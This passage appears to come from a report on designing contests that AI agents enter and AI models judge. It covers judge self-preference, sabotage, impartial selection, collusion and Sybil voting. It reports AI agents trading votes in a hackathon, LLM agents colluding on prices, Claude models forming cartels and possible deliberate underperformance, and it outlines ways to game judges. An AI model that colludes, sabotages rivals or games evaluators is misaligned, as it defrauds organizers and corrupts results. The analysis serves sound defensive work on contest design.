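| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.3 |

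As a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol would have moved its own answers from the middle of the field to near the top. Claude Opus 5 appears to favor itself less, but the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so it had little room to rank them higher.

Hiding the authors' names from the judges does not eliminate self-preference. The judges saw no names in the main experiment, and when Ansari and colleagues revealed them, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same questions. Dropping the scoring criteria also made little difference. The bias was about half as large in simulated conversations with patients.

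Doctors have not finished checking the answers, so a model that disagrees with the other judges about its own work could occasionally be right. But it is unlikely that all eight models were right and that every disagreement happened to favor the judge's own work.

The preference extends to related models. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, no judge saw its own answers, but each family's judge gave answers from its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Familiarity seems to explain part of this. On average, each word fragment in an answer from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge as one from another family. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability caused the effect.

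A contestant can also resemble the judge because it learned from the judge's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had these three larger models judge contests between the copies. When copies trained on GPT-4o and Gemini competed, each did much better when its own teacher was the judge. For the larger of the two small models, the average effect was equivalent to two equally good copies each winning 64% of comparisons under their own teacher and 36% under the other's. There was almost no effect between GPT-4o and Llama, so the problem depends on which models are involved.

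In a contest, an operator who knows which model is the judge could take advantage of this by entering an agent built on the same model. Asking that model to rewrite the final text might also help. Neither would necessarily break a rule, and the operator might do either by accident.

The best remedy is probably to choose judges from model families that no contestant has used. If contestants use too many families for that, the organizer can compare entries in pairs and leave out any judge related to either one. Scoring each entry separately and averaging the scores from its unrelated judges would be unfair, because entries would have different judges and some judges give higher marks than others. Either approach requires operators to declare which models they used. They may not know what data those models learned from, so preference leakage could persist even if everyone is honest.

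### Who pays for the test

A judge can be technically secure and still depend on a contestant. The best-known recent case is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organization Epoch AI created to measure what AI models can do. OpenAI's o3 set a record on it in December 2024. OpenAI had also paid for the problems, and a January 2025 post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to this.

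Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had the problems and solutions for all but 50 that Epoch was still finalizing. For those 50, OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

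Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Most believed only Epoch would use their work, according to the post reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with them and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part.

There is no evidence here that OpenAI cheated. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but the agreement was verbal, and outsiders had no obvious way to check it. Even without training on the problems, a company could use them to decide which version of a model to release. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported its result accurately. But The Decoder reported that he told readers "Epoch can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the remaining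 problems.

The 50 withheld solutions were a safeguard, but a fairly weak one. If a model can solve 25% of problems of this kind, its score on 50 of them would typically be off by about 6 percentage points through luck alone. The gap between its scores on the known and withheld problems would have to exceed about 13 points before luck became an unlikely explanation. A smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed and might still decide a close contest.

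Disclosure lets other contestants decide whether to enter and how seriously to take the result, but it doesn't remove the sponsor's advantage. An organizer who accepts money from a contestant should therefore withhold both the final problems and the solutions from that contestant. If the sponsor insists on seeing them, its agents should compete without being eligible for the prize.

### Who chooses the judges

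Winter sports offer better evidence on how the choice of judges affects their bias. The economist Eric Zitzewitz compared the scores judges gave athletes from their own country with the scores other judges gave the same performances. Ansari and colleagues used the same approach for AI judges. Zitzewitz found national favoritism in both ski jumping and figure skating, but the two sports dealt with it differently.

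In Dartmouth's *Ski Jumping Gets Olympic Judging Right* (2014), Zitzewitz explains that ski jumping's international federation chose the Olympic judges and tended to pick those least biased toward their compatriots. In figure skating, national federations chose the judges and tended to pick the most biased. Favoring compatriots therefore improved a skating judge's chance of going to the Olympics but reduced a ski jumping judge's.

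Ski jumping judges tended to offset a colleague's bias by marking the favored athlete lower, while skating judges seemed to trade votes and form blocs. Both sports discard extreme scores to limit any one judge's influence, and Zitzewitz concluded that both discard too many. He suggested that this may have encouraged vote trading in skating, perhaps because a biased judge whose score would otherwise be thrown out needs allies.

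After a judging scandal at the 2002 Olympics, skating's governing body stopped revealing which judge had given which score, hoping to protect judges from pressure by their federations. But Zitzewitz found that favoritism increased, according to Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*. Secrecy may not be the whole explanation, because the sport also changed how it ranked skaters from the judges' scores in this period. Zitzewitz recommended publishing every judge's scores so that independent researchers could look for bias.

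Publishing judges' scores makes bias easier to see, but it doesn't settle what to do about it. At the 2026 Winter Olympics, a French judge in the ice dance favored the French couple over the American couple by nearly eight points in the free dance. Without that judge's scores, the Americans would have won gold, according to AP. Reuters' *Olympics-Figure skating-ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026) reports that nearly 17,000 people had signed a petition for an investigation, but the International Skating Union stood by the result. One large difference doesn't prove bias, since judges can honestly disagree. A pattern over many events would be stronger evidence, so a public record of scores is useful.

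For agent contests, the ski jumping model seems clearly better. The organizer should choose the judges itself and drop any that have favored a related contestant. Letting competing AI companies supply the judges would repeat skating's mistake, and the measured self-preference suggests that the judging would be biased even if no company tried to influence its model.

Publishing AI judges' scores lets contestants check the organizer's choice of judges, but it won't make the judges behave better, because they aren't motivated by reputation. An operator who knows the exact judge and its instructions can test thousands of entries against a copy before submitting one, so organizers can keep these details secret until the deadline and publish them with the scores afterward.

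### What a panel of AI judges adds

Organizers can use several judges to reduce the influence of a bad one. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if all nine always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of where a real panel falls between these extremes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much information as

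k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However many judges the organizer adds, this number can't rise above 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.4, for example, even a thousand judges are worth no more than 2.5 independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, 100 people had also given an answer, and Kohli counted the majority's answer as correct. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar calculation for 21 combinations of models and prompts that judged labels for e-commerce data. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The measured correlations were:

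| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: small open models and prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

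Agreement among AI judges is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time; if their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of these questions were ambiguous, and a judge that disagreed with most people wasn't always unreasonable. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only as much evidence as 2.7 independent judges would.

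Choosing judges from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so diversity helped. But in Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family slightly reduced the panel's independence, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult questions. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike.

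Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of strong and weak models were much more independent, with a correlation of only about 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. But a panel needs accurate judges as well as independent ones. On one dataset, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. On another, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. An organizer can't tell which panel will work better without testing both on entries of known quality.

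It is also unclear whether a panel beats its best member. The *SynthAVE* panel did, but Kohli's panel was practically tied with the best judge on one dataset and worse on three others, by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. More complicated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. However, Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best judge. Organizers usually don't have those answers, and without them a panel may still be the safer choice.

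The case for panels is stronger when the problem is favoritism. If one judge in a panel of eight moves its own model's entry up by 1.22 places, the entry's average rank improves by only 0.15 places. But a panel with one judge from every contestant's model family would still not be neutral, because some models favor themselves much more than other models do. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise results compared with a panel that weighted all four families equally.

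These correlations describe ordinary mistakes, and a deliberately manipulated entry might fool more of the panel or less of it. Organizers should therefore test the whole panel on manipulated entries, not just each judge separately. They should also not count every vote as independent evidence when deciding whether one contestant is better. Hossain and colleagues ran repeated tests in which ten judges each compared 100 pairs of answers. On one type of question, treating the 1,000 votes as independent produced a statistically significant winner in 79% of tests, while counting each pair once produced one in 52%.

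In Kohli's experiment, five AI judges provided 90% as much independent information as nine. An organizer who already has about five would probably do better to spend any remaining money on human judges. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent judges on the same questions, about twice as many as the AI panel was worth. People are too slow and expensive to judge thousands of entries, but they can check the few that are close to winning a prize.

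## Sabotage of rivals and contestants who judge each other

Organizers who can't afford enough independent judges sometimes have contestants judge each other. This is cheap, and each new entry adds a judge. But it lets contestants lower their rivals' scores, and when prizes depend on rank, that can help a contestant as much as doing better work.

### Why a wide prize spread encourages sabotage

Personnel managers often argue that more equal pay reduces conflict among workers. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) gives an economic argument for this view. If workers' rewards depend on how they compare with each other, smaller pay differences reduce uncooperative behavior that harms the firm, so making pay somewhat more equal is efficient.

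The tournament model needs only one addition to show why. Suppose a contestant can take d points off its rival's score. The first contestant's chance of winning is then

G(e₁ + d₁ − e₂ − d₂)

where e is quality, as before. Only the gap between the two scores matters, so taking a point off the rival's score helps exactly as much as adding a point of quality. A wider prize spread therefore increases sabotage along with quality, just as it increases the manipulation of one's own score.

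Sabotage is especially expensive for the organizer if it damages the rival's work and not just its score. In the earlier example with a $10,000 spread, if taking points off a rival's work costs as much as inflating one's own score did, each contestant produces 14.1 points of quality and destroys 7.1 points of the other's. The organizer then receives two entries of about 7 points each. At $282 a point, each entry is worth about $2,000, but its contestant has spent about $3,000 on work and sabotage. The best spread falls to about $3,300, half of what it was when contestants could inflate their own scores but not damage each other's work.

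### Which rivals are worth attacking

In a larger field, the return depends on whether the sabotage affects one rival or all of them. An agent that uses up the computing time on a shared server slows down every rival at once. Taking a point off every rival's score is worth as much as adding a point to one's own, however large the field. Taking a point off one rival's score is worth much less in a large field, because the saboteur still has to beat everyone else. For equally good contestants competing for a single $10,000 prize, with the same amount of luck as in that example, the values are:

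| Contestants | One point more for oneself, or one less for every rival | One point less for a single rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $282 | $282 |
| 3 | $282 | $141 |
| 5 | $233 | $58 |
| 10 | $154 | $17 |
| 20 | $93 | $5 |

Attacks on individual rivals are therefore mainly a problem in small contests, such as a final between a few agents. In large contests, organizers should worry more about anything contestants share.

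Strong contestants are the most valuable targets for sabotage. Suppose one of 20 contestants has a 50% chance of winning $10,000, and the other 19 each have a 2.6% chance. If one of the 19 knocks out the favorite, its chance doubles, which is worth $263. Knocking out one of the other 18 would be worth only about $7, assuming that the remaining contestants' relative chances stay the same.

The other 18 contestants also gain $263 each when the favorite drops out, so each would prefer that someone else did the sabotage. This protects the favorite somewhat, but less if one operator has many entries. An operator with ten of the 19 weaker entries would gain $2,630. Organizers can make the favorite harder to identify by replacing names on the leaderboard with pseudonyms that change daily.

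### Sabotage in the laboratory

People usually hide sabotage, so most of the good evidence comes from experiments. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) put students in groups of one employer and three workers. The employer set the total pay and the gap between the winner's pay and each loser's pay. Each worker then chose how much effort to exert, from 0 to 100, and how much to sabotage the others, from 0 to 50, and both cost the worker money. A worker's output was their effort plus luck, minus the sabotage by the other two. Each group played 30 rounds, and 336 students took part across five versions of the experiment.

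The theory predicts how much each quantity should change when the employer moves from equal pay to the widest spread, which was 192 units of the experiment's currency. The actual changes were much smaller:

| | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | +56 | +20.9 |
| Sabotage | +16 | +8.2 |
| Output | +24 | +4.7 |

The wider spread increased effort, but sabotage cancelled most of the benefit because each worker suffered sabotage from two others. Output rose slightly with the spread over the whole range, but the gain at the widest spread was too small to distinguish from zero.

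Employers seem to have noticed the problem. They chose unequal pay in 59% of rounds, compared with about 85% in a version without sabotage.

Raising everyone's pay equally increased effort by about 9 points and had no clear effect on sabotage. This supports the earlier advice to attract entrants by raising all the prizes rather than widening the gaps between them. However, Harbring and Irlenbusch think the students worked harder to repay the employer's generosity, and an operator running an agent probably would not do the same.

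In the main version, the instructions called effort and sabotage "A" and "B". When the instructions described a workplace and used the word "sabotage", average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1. But in rounds with unequal pay, it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, which could be due to chance. A rule that names and condemns sabotage is worth having, but this experiment gives little reason to rely on it when a prize is at stake.

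Letting all four players exchange messages reduced sabotage to 4.4, partly because groups agreed on high, equal pay. The effect disappeared in the last round, when players had no future rounds to consider, so communication is unlikely to help in a contest that runs only once.

There is also some evidence from professional soccer, where Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied a rule change that increased the reward for winning. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) reports that teams put more effort into both scoring and dirty play after the change, and that the number of goals stayed the same.

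### When contestants rate each other

Carpenter and colleagues studied a subtler kind of sabotage, in which workers misreport the quality of each other's work. They paid 160 students, in groups of eight, to spend 30 minutes preparing letters and hand-addressing the envelopes. Afterward, each student counted the envelopes that each of the other seven had finished and rated the quality of one on a scale from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same. The researchers also hired a mail carrier, who had no stake in the result, to count and rate all the envelopes.

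All the students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In some groups, the student with the highest adjusted output also won $25. The other students' ratings affected pay in some groups but not in others. On average, each student produced:

| Payment | Envelopes | Envelopes adjusted for quality by the mail carrier | Envelopes adjusted for quality by the other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
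| $25 bonus, based on the supervisor's rating | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| $25 bonus, based on the supervisor's and students' ratings | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus increased output when only the supervisor's rating counted. When the students' ratings counted too, adjusted output was 22% lower, which was below the level with no bonus. In that case, students underrated each other by about two envelopes. They underrated each other by almost one envelope even when their ratings didn't affect the prize, so competition seems to bias judges who have nothing to gain.

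Students sabotaged stronger rivals more, as the theory predicts. If one student had finished four more envelopes than another, the second student typically reported a difference of three. Reporting zero for every rival would have given a student the best chance of winning, but only nine of about 280 counts were zero. An agent that simply looks for the best strategy might report zero every time.

The fall in output may come from discouragement. Only 60% of students in the groups with peer ratings said they had expected the others to report their output correctly, and adjusting for this expectation removed the fall. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because the students answered after the session, when they already knew how they had worked and rated others. An operator who expects unfair ratings has a similar reason to spend less on an entry.

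*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) describes an experiment in which contestants did creative work. According to The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, 144 participants drew images on a computer, submitted them to one of several exhibitions, and rated three other participants' images from 0 to 10. Images with high ratings went on display and earned money. In one condition, every displayed image earned a fixed amount. In the competitive condition, the successful artists split the reward, so each additional success reduced the others' shares.

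Under competition, many reviewers deliberately gave low ratings to images submitted to the same exhibition as their own. Reviewers also agreed with each other less. The rejection rate rose by 20%, according to RealKM's *Brain power* (2016). The researchers then had 620 outside raters judge the images. Reviewers had rejected more good images with competition and accepted more poor ones without it, so overall accuracy was the same. The images became more diverse under competition, which an organizer looking for new ideas might value.

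This result suggests that contests with several tracks could have contestants judge only entries in tracks they have not entered. If each track has its own prizes, these judges gain nothing by lowering a score.

### Scores, rankings and a test for sabotage

The form of the ballot also affects how easy it is to cheat. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, point out that if the organizer averages numerical scores, a selfish reviewer should always give every rival the lowest score. The reviewer can do this without knowing which entry is best. For example, if two reviewers give an entry 8 out of 10 and a third gives it 0, its average falls to 5.3.

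If reviewers have to rank entries instead, moving one rival down moves another up. In an example with five contestants who each rank three others, Stelmakh and colleagues found no fixed way of rearranging an honest ranking that always helps the reviewer's own entry. The best lie depends on where that entry stands. This makes cheating harder but not impossible, since an agent can compare its own entry with the ones it reviews.

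It also makes sabotage easier to detect, because the ranking a saboteur gives depends on the quality of its own entry, while an honest reviewer's should not. Stelmakh and colleagues' test checks whether reviewers' rankings help their own entries more than they help entries those reviewers did not see. The test can indicate sabotage within the group, but not who is responsible.

The test works best if the organizer assigns reviewers at random and a reviewer's honest opinions don't depend on its own entry. AI contestants may not meet the second condition. As the previous section showed, models tend to favor text that resembles their own, so even an honest agent's rankings could depend on its entry.

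### Impartial selection

An organizer can also choose the winner by a rule that gives contestants nothing to gain by lying. A selection rule is impartial if no contestant can affect its own chance of winning by how it votes. Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin analyzed such rules in a 2013 paper on nominations for a prize. One of the simplest is the partition method, which Noga Alon and colleagues proposed in *Sum of Us* (2009).

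Suppose eight agents, A to H, have entered, with A's entry the best and H's the worst. The organizer draws lots, which make B, D, E and G voters and A, C, F and H candidates. Each voter approves the candidates whose entries it considers good enough, and candidates do not vote. The candidate with the most approvals wins, so if A gets four approvals, C three, F one and H none, A wins. B is A's closest rival but cannot win however it votes, so it has no reason to withhold approval from A.

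The method is less accurate because the best agent becomes a voter half the time and then cannot win. Even if the voters always identify the best candidate, the chances of winning are:

| Agent | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| A | 50% |
| B | 29% |
| C | 14% |
| D | 6% |
| E | 1% |

The organizer's loss depends on how much the entries differ in quality. If A and B are almost equally good, the organizer loses little when B wins. If A is the only agent to have solved the problem, the organizer has a 50% chance of paying for a failed attempt.

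More complicated rules can't remove this problem. *Optimal Impartial Selection* (2013) shows that no impartial rule can guarantee a winner with, on average, more than half as many votes as the most popular contestant. To see why, suppose there are only two contestants, A and B, and they vote for each other. At least one of them, say B, wins no more than half the time. If B withdraws its vote for A, an impartial rule can't change B's chance of winning. B is now the only contestant who has received a vote, but the rule still chooses B at most half the time.

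Offering two equal prizes reduces the loss. The two groups of four can judge each other, with $5,000 for the best entry in each group. A then always wins a prize, and B wins the other one 57% of the time. The organizer should not hold a final between the two winners, because contestants would then have a reason to pick a weak opponent from the group they judge. Contestants in different groups can still exchange votes, as agents did in Circle's hackathon.

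For contests with many winners, *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) proposes a more refined version called Exact Dollar Partition, which sets the number of winners from each group based on how highly the other groups rated its members. In the paper's experiments, it selected good contestants more often than any earlier impartial method.

Selection rules that avoid chance have weak worst-case guarantees, though they may look fairer than drawing lots. *Deterministic Impartial Selection with Weights* (2023) improves on earlier rules of this kind. With k winners from n contestants, its rule guarantees about k/(2n) of the best possible vote total, compared with 1/k before. For 20 winners out of 100, that is about 10% instead of 5%. Real contests would usually do much better than this worst case, but an organizer who can use random groups probably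 should.

Stelmakh and colleagues mention two further drawbacks of impartial rules. The first is that these rules use fewer of the available judgments. In the example with eight agents and one prize, the voters make 16 judgments, compared with 56 if every agent judged every other. The second is that reviewers may take less care, since judging well no longer helps them either. An organizer can address this by mixing in a few entries of known quality and paying a small fee to reviewers who judge those accurately.

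These drawbacks are worth accepting only if sabotage would otherwise do more damage. The envelope experiment suggests that it easily could when ratings decide a large bonus. Independent judges for the leading entries are usually better than either form of peer judging, if the organizer can afford them.

### Tests that contestants set for each other

Contestants can also test each other instead of giving opinions. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), language models wrote short programs and challenged each other to predict the output. Running each program gave the right answer, so no model's opinion affected the marking.

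In each of the game's 50 rounds, every model had three tries to write a question that ran without errors, came with nine wrong answers and differed enough from the model's earlier questions. Every model then answered every question, including its own. Each time, it saw the right answer and three of the wrong ones in random order. Gould and colleagues repeated this until they had a fairly precise estimate of how often the model was right, which takes about 100 attempts when a model is right half the time.

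They then compared the models in pairs on each question. The model with the higher success rate won, and differences of less than 5 percentage points counted as draws. They ranked the models from these results using TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Claude Sonnet 4 came first of six models with a rating of 30.7, and the others scored between 21.7 and 25.7.

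Objective marking doesn't stop contestants from choosing questions that suit them. The prompt encouraged this by asking for questions that the model could answer and its rivals could not. Gould and colleagues looked at the questions that each model wrote and could itself answer correctly more than 55% of the time. Within this set, four of the six models had their largest advantage over the others on their own questions, and a fifth came close. The sixth, Claude Haiku 3.5, had written no questions that it could answer this reliably.

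Part of this advantage comes from the filter, because selecting the questions a model answers well raises its score on its own questions. But a contestant can use the same filter by testing itself on many draft questions and submitting only those it gets right. In an open contest, an operator could go further and give its agent prepared questions with memorized answers. The organizer can prevent both by not counting a contestant's answers to its own questions.

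A contestant could still use its questions to hurt a particular rival. On one question in the experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash was always right and Claude Sonnet 3.5 always wrong, although Sonnet ranked higher overall. A contestant that could find such questions deliberately could lower the leader's score without breaking any rule.

The models didn't seem very good at this. In a separate test with four models, giving them more information about past questions and results hardly affected the ranking. Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 did write harder questions for their rivals as the main game went on. These models are now old, and Gould and colleagues expect more capable ones to make better use of the information. They also mention that a model could deliberately do badly early on.

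SKATE is only indirect evidence about sabotage by AI agents. The models were following instructions when they wrote questions that their rivals would fail, and they couldn't damage a rival's work. The experiments with envelopes, images and chosen levels of sabotage all studied people. These studies show which incentives and opportunities to worry about, but not how often AI agents would sabotage each other in a contest with prizes.

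Organizers can remove the opportunity in SKATE without waiting for better evidence, by having non-competing models write the questions. Gould and colleagues found that questions from four weaker models clearly separated Sonnet 3.5 from Sonnet 4, and that the ranking stayed much the same when the two Sonnet models also wrote questions. This comparison included only two stronger models, so an organizer should first check that the weaker models' questions are hard enough to separate the actual contestants.

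## Collusion, multiple identities and cheating that spreads

Contestants who judge each other can trade favors as well as attack each other. In February 2026, Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, let the contestants in its hackathon choose the winners, and some AI agents offered to trade favors.

### A hackathon without outside judges

Circle held the hackathon on Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents. Over five days, agents could compete in three tracks for a total of $30,000. Circle's *Meet the Winners of Our First USDC OpenClaw Hackathon* (2026) explains that an agent could win only if it submitted a project in the required format and voted on at least five others.

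Circle's *Altruist and Adversary* (2026) reports that agents submitted 204 projects and cast 1,851 votes, 499 of them (27%) for projects that broke the submission rules. Some agents voted for themselves or voted several times for the same project, yet never cast the five votes needed to be eligible for a prize. Missing those votes disqualified several popular projects, some of which Circle thinks would otherwise have won.

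Other agents offered to vote for any project whose agent voted for theirs, and one such offer drew 99 comments. The tournament model shows why vote swaps are attractive. In the earlier example of 20 equal contestants and a $10,000 prize, an extra point is worth $93 to the contestant who receives it and costs each rival about $5. If a vote is worth a point, two contestants who swap votes each gain about $88 at the expense of the other 18, though they would gain nothing if they were the only two contestants.

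It is unclear how much of this the agents did on their own. When Circle asked chatbots to write a similar offer, some refused, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, while GPT-5.2 Thinking wrote one but warned that it might break the rules. People could also get past Moltbook's checks and post as agents. The most popular comment on the hackathon's announcement was the opening of the *Bee Movie* script, a common internet joke that a person probably posted. The hackathon is therefore good evidence that this kind of voting attracts manipulation, but weaker evidence about what agents do when nobody directs them.

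Circle's rules didn't forbid trading votes, and the company recommends that future organizers ban collusion explicitly. A ban is easy to add and makes clear what the organizer wants, but the experiments with "don't cheat" instructions suggest it won't stop every agent. Organizers can also ignore votes that two contestants cast for each other. Three contestants could get around this by voting in a circle, so it works best against casual trades.

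### When collusion lasts

Contestants can also agree to do less work. If two contestants both submit minimal entries, each still has an even chance of winning for little work. But either could then win easily by doing slightly more, so such an agreement usually lasts only if they expect to compete again and value those later contests enough.

Economists compare three amounts. C is what a contestant earns in each contest while it and its rival keep the agreement. D is what it earns in the one contest where it breaks the agreement and its rival doesn't. P is what it earns in each later contest, when both compete in earnest. They also use δ, which is how much a contestant values a dollar from the next contest compared with a dollar now. δ is lower if the contestant is impatient or may not meet the same rival again.

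Keeping the agreement forever is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

and breaking it now is worth

D + δP / (1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

Suppose the prize is 100, honest effort costs 30, and doing just enough to beat a minimal entry costs 5. If two contestants agree to submit minimal entries, which cost nothing, each earns 50 on average, so C = 50. A contestant who breaks the agreement spends 5 and wins the prize, so D = 95. If both compete honestly, each spends 30 and wins half the time, so P = 20. The agreement can last if δ is at least 45/75, or 0.6. If the contestants are patient and the contests frequent, this means roughly a 60% chance of meeting again after each contest.

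An organizer can make collusion harder without detecting it:

| Contest | C | D | P | Lowest δ at which collusion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 95 | 20 | 0.60 |
| Contestants notice a broken agreement only after two contests | 50 | 95 | 20 | 0.77 |
| Entries must meet a standard that costs 20 to reach | 30 | 75 | 20 | 0.82 |
| Five contestants, who would each spend 12 on honest effort | 20 | 95 | 8 | 0.86 |

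A minimum standard seems the most useful of these changes because it also prevents the organizer from paying for a nearly empty entry. If luck affects the result, the organizer can also delay contestants' detection of a broken collusion agreement by not publishing entries. A contestant who loses once then can't tell whether its partner broke the agreement or was lucky.

The formula assumes that nobody can enforce the agreement. Operators who trust each other can share the prize, and agents that control digital wallets could lock money in a program that pays out automatically if one side breaks its promise. They could then collude even in a one-off contest. The formula also doesn't apply to two entries with the same operator, who loses nothing when one of them beats the other.

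### Sumo wrestlers and language models

In *Winning Isn't Everything* (2002), the economists Mark Duggan and Steven Levitt found strong evidence of collusion in Japanese sumo. A top wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament, and the eighth win matters far more to his rank than the seventh or the ninth. A wrestler with seven wins and seven losses therefore has more to gain from the last bout than an opponent with eight wins has to lose.

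Wrestlers who needed the eighth win won much more often than their records predicted. Levitt and Stephen Dubner later reported in *Freakonomics* (2005) that wrestlers with seven wins beat opponents with eight about 80% of the time in the last bout, although their past results predicted about half. The next time the same two met with less at stake, the earlier winner won only about 40% of the time. This reversal is hard to explain by extra effort in the first bout, but a returned favor would explain it.

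The pattern also fits the formula. Duggan and Levitt found that wrestlers won these crucial bouts more often against opponents they had often faced before, and less often in the last year of their careers, when they had fewer chances to return a favor. In 2011, Japan's sumo association canceled a tournament after police found text messages about fixed bouts on wrestlers' phones.

A contest for AI agents can create the same opportunity if one more win would put an agent in the final and its opponent has already qualified. Organizers can avoid this by making each win worth about the same, or by running all the decisive games at once so that nobody knows who needs to win.

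In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4-based agents set prices for two competing firms. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody told them to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Agents in a repeated contest could similarly settle on low effort if one notices that holding back saves money and that its rival then holds back too.

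More recently, Claude models formed cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing businesses. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic traced this partly to training meant to make Claude resist hostile agents. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic left out this training and some business training, and the behavior disappeared. The tendency to collude therefore seems to depend a good deal on how a company trains its model, so an organizer can't assume that all models have it or that the next version will.

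### Copies that coordinate without communicating

Copies of one model may favor each other's entries without exchanging messages, because models acting as judges tend to prefer their own answers even when nobody reveals who wrote them. If 30 of the voters in an agent hackathon run on the same model, their votes will lean toward entries from that model, much as if they had made a deal. A ban on collusion won't prevent this, because the agents haven't agreed to anything.

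A copy might also hold back because it expects the other copies to do the same. In the example with a prize of 100, suppose two copies of a model meet only once, and each can submit a minimal entry or spend 5 to beat one. If both submit minimal entries, each earns 50. If both spend 5, each earns 45. If only one spends 5, it earns 95 and the other earns nothing. A copy therefore does better with a minimal entry only if it is more than 95% sure that the other will make the same choice it does. Different instructions or tools would often reduce that confidence, so this kind of cooperation is probably fragile. It is most likely in large groups of identical agents with identical instructions.

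Shared mistakes seem a more immediate danger. Anderson argues that when one copy of a model misbehaves in a particular situation, other copies are likely to do the same in that situation. He recommends using models from a different family to monitor agents. The same precaution makes sense for the models that check entries after a contest.

### Rigging a vote

An operator with many accounts can vote for its own project without negotiating with anyone. In Circle's hackathon, the average project received about nine votes, so 20 extra accounts could have put an ordinary project far ahead of most others.

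Public registries of AI agents give some idea of how often one party poses as many reviewers. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain and letting others rate them. It forbids owners from rating their own agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined three blockchains that use the standard and flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as Sybil identities. Removing these reviewers' ratings left 87% of the rated agents on the blockchain Base with no valid ratings. The median cost of faking or destroying a reputation ranged from about a quarter of a cent to 5.5 cents.

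Some flagged reviewers may be innocent, since using the same service can make their activity look coordinated. But even the lowest estimate is high enough to make a simple count of ratings useless. A rule against voting for oneself is easy to evade when a new identity costs less than a cent. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that such markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of operators.

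Chatbot Arena hides which model wrote each reply, which should stop people from voting for a favorite. In the 2025 paper *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed that an attacker could identify the model behind a reply with more than 95% accuracy. In an offline simulation, roughly a thousand dishonest votes were enough to change the leaderboard.

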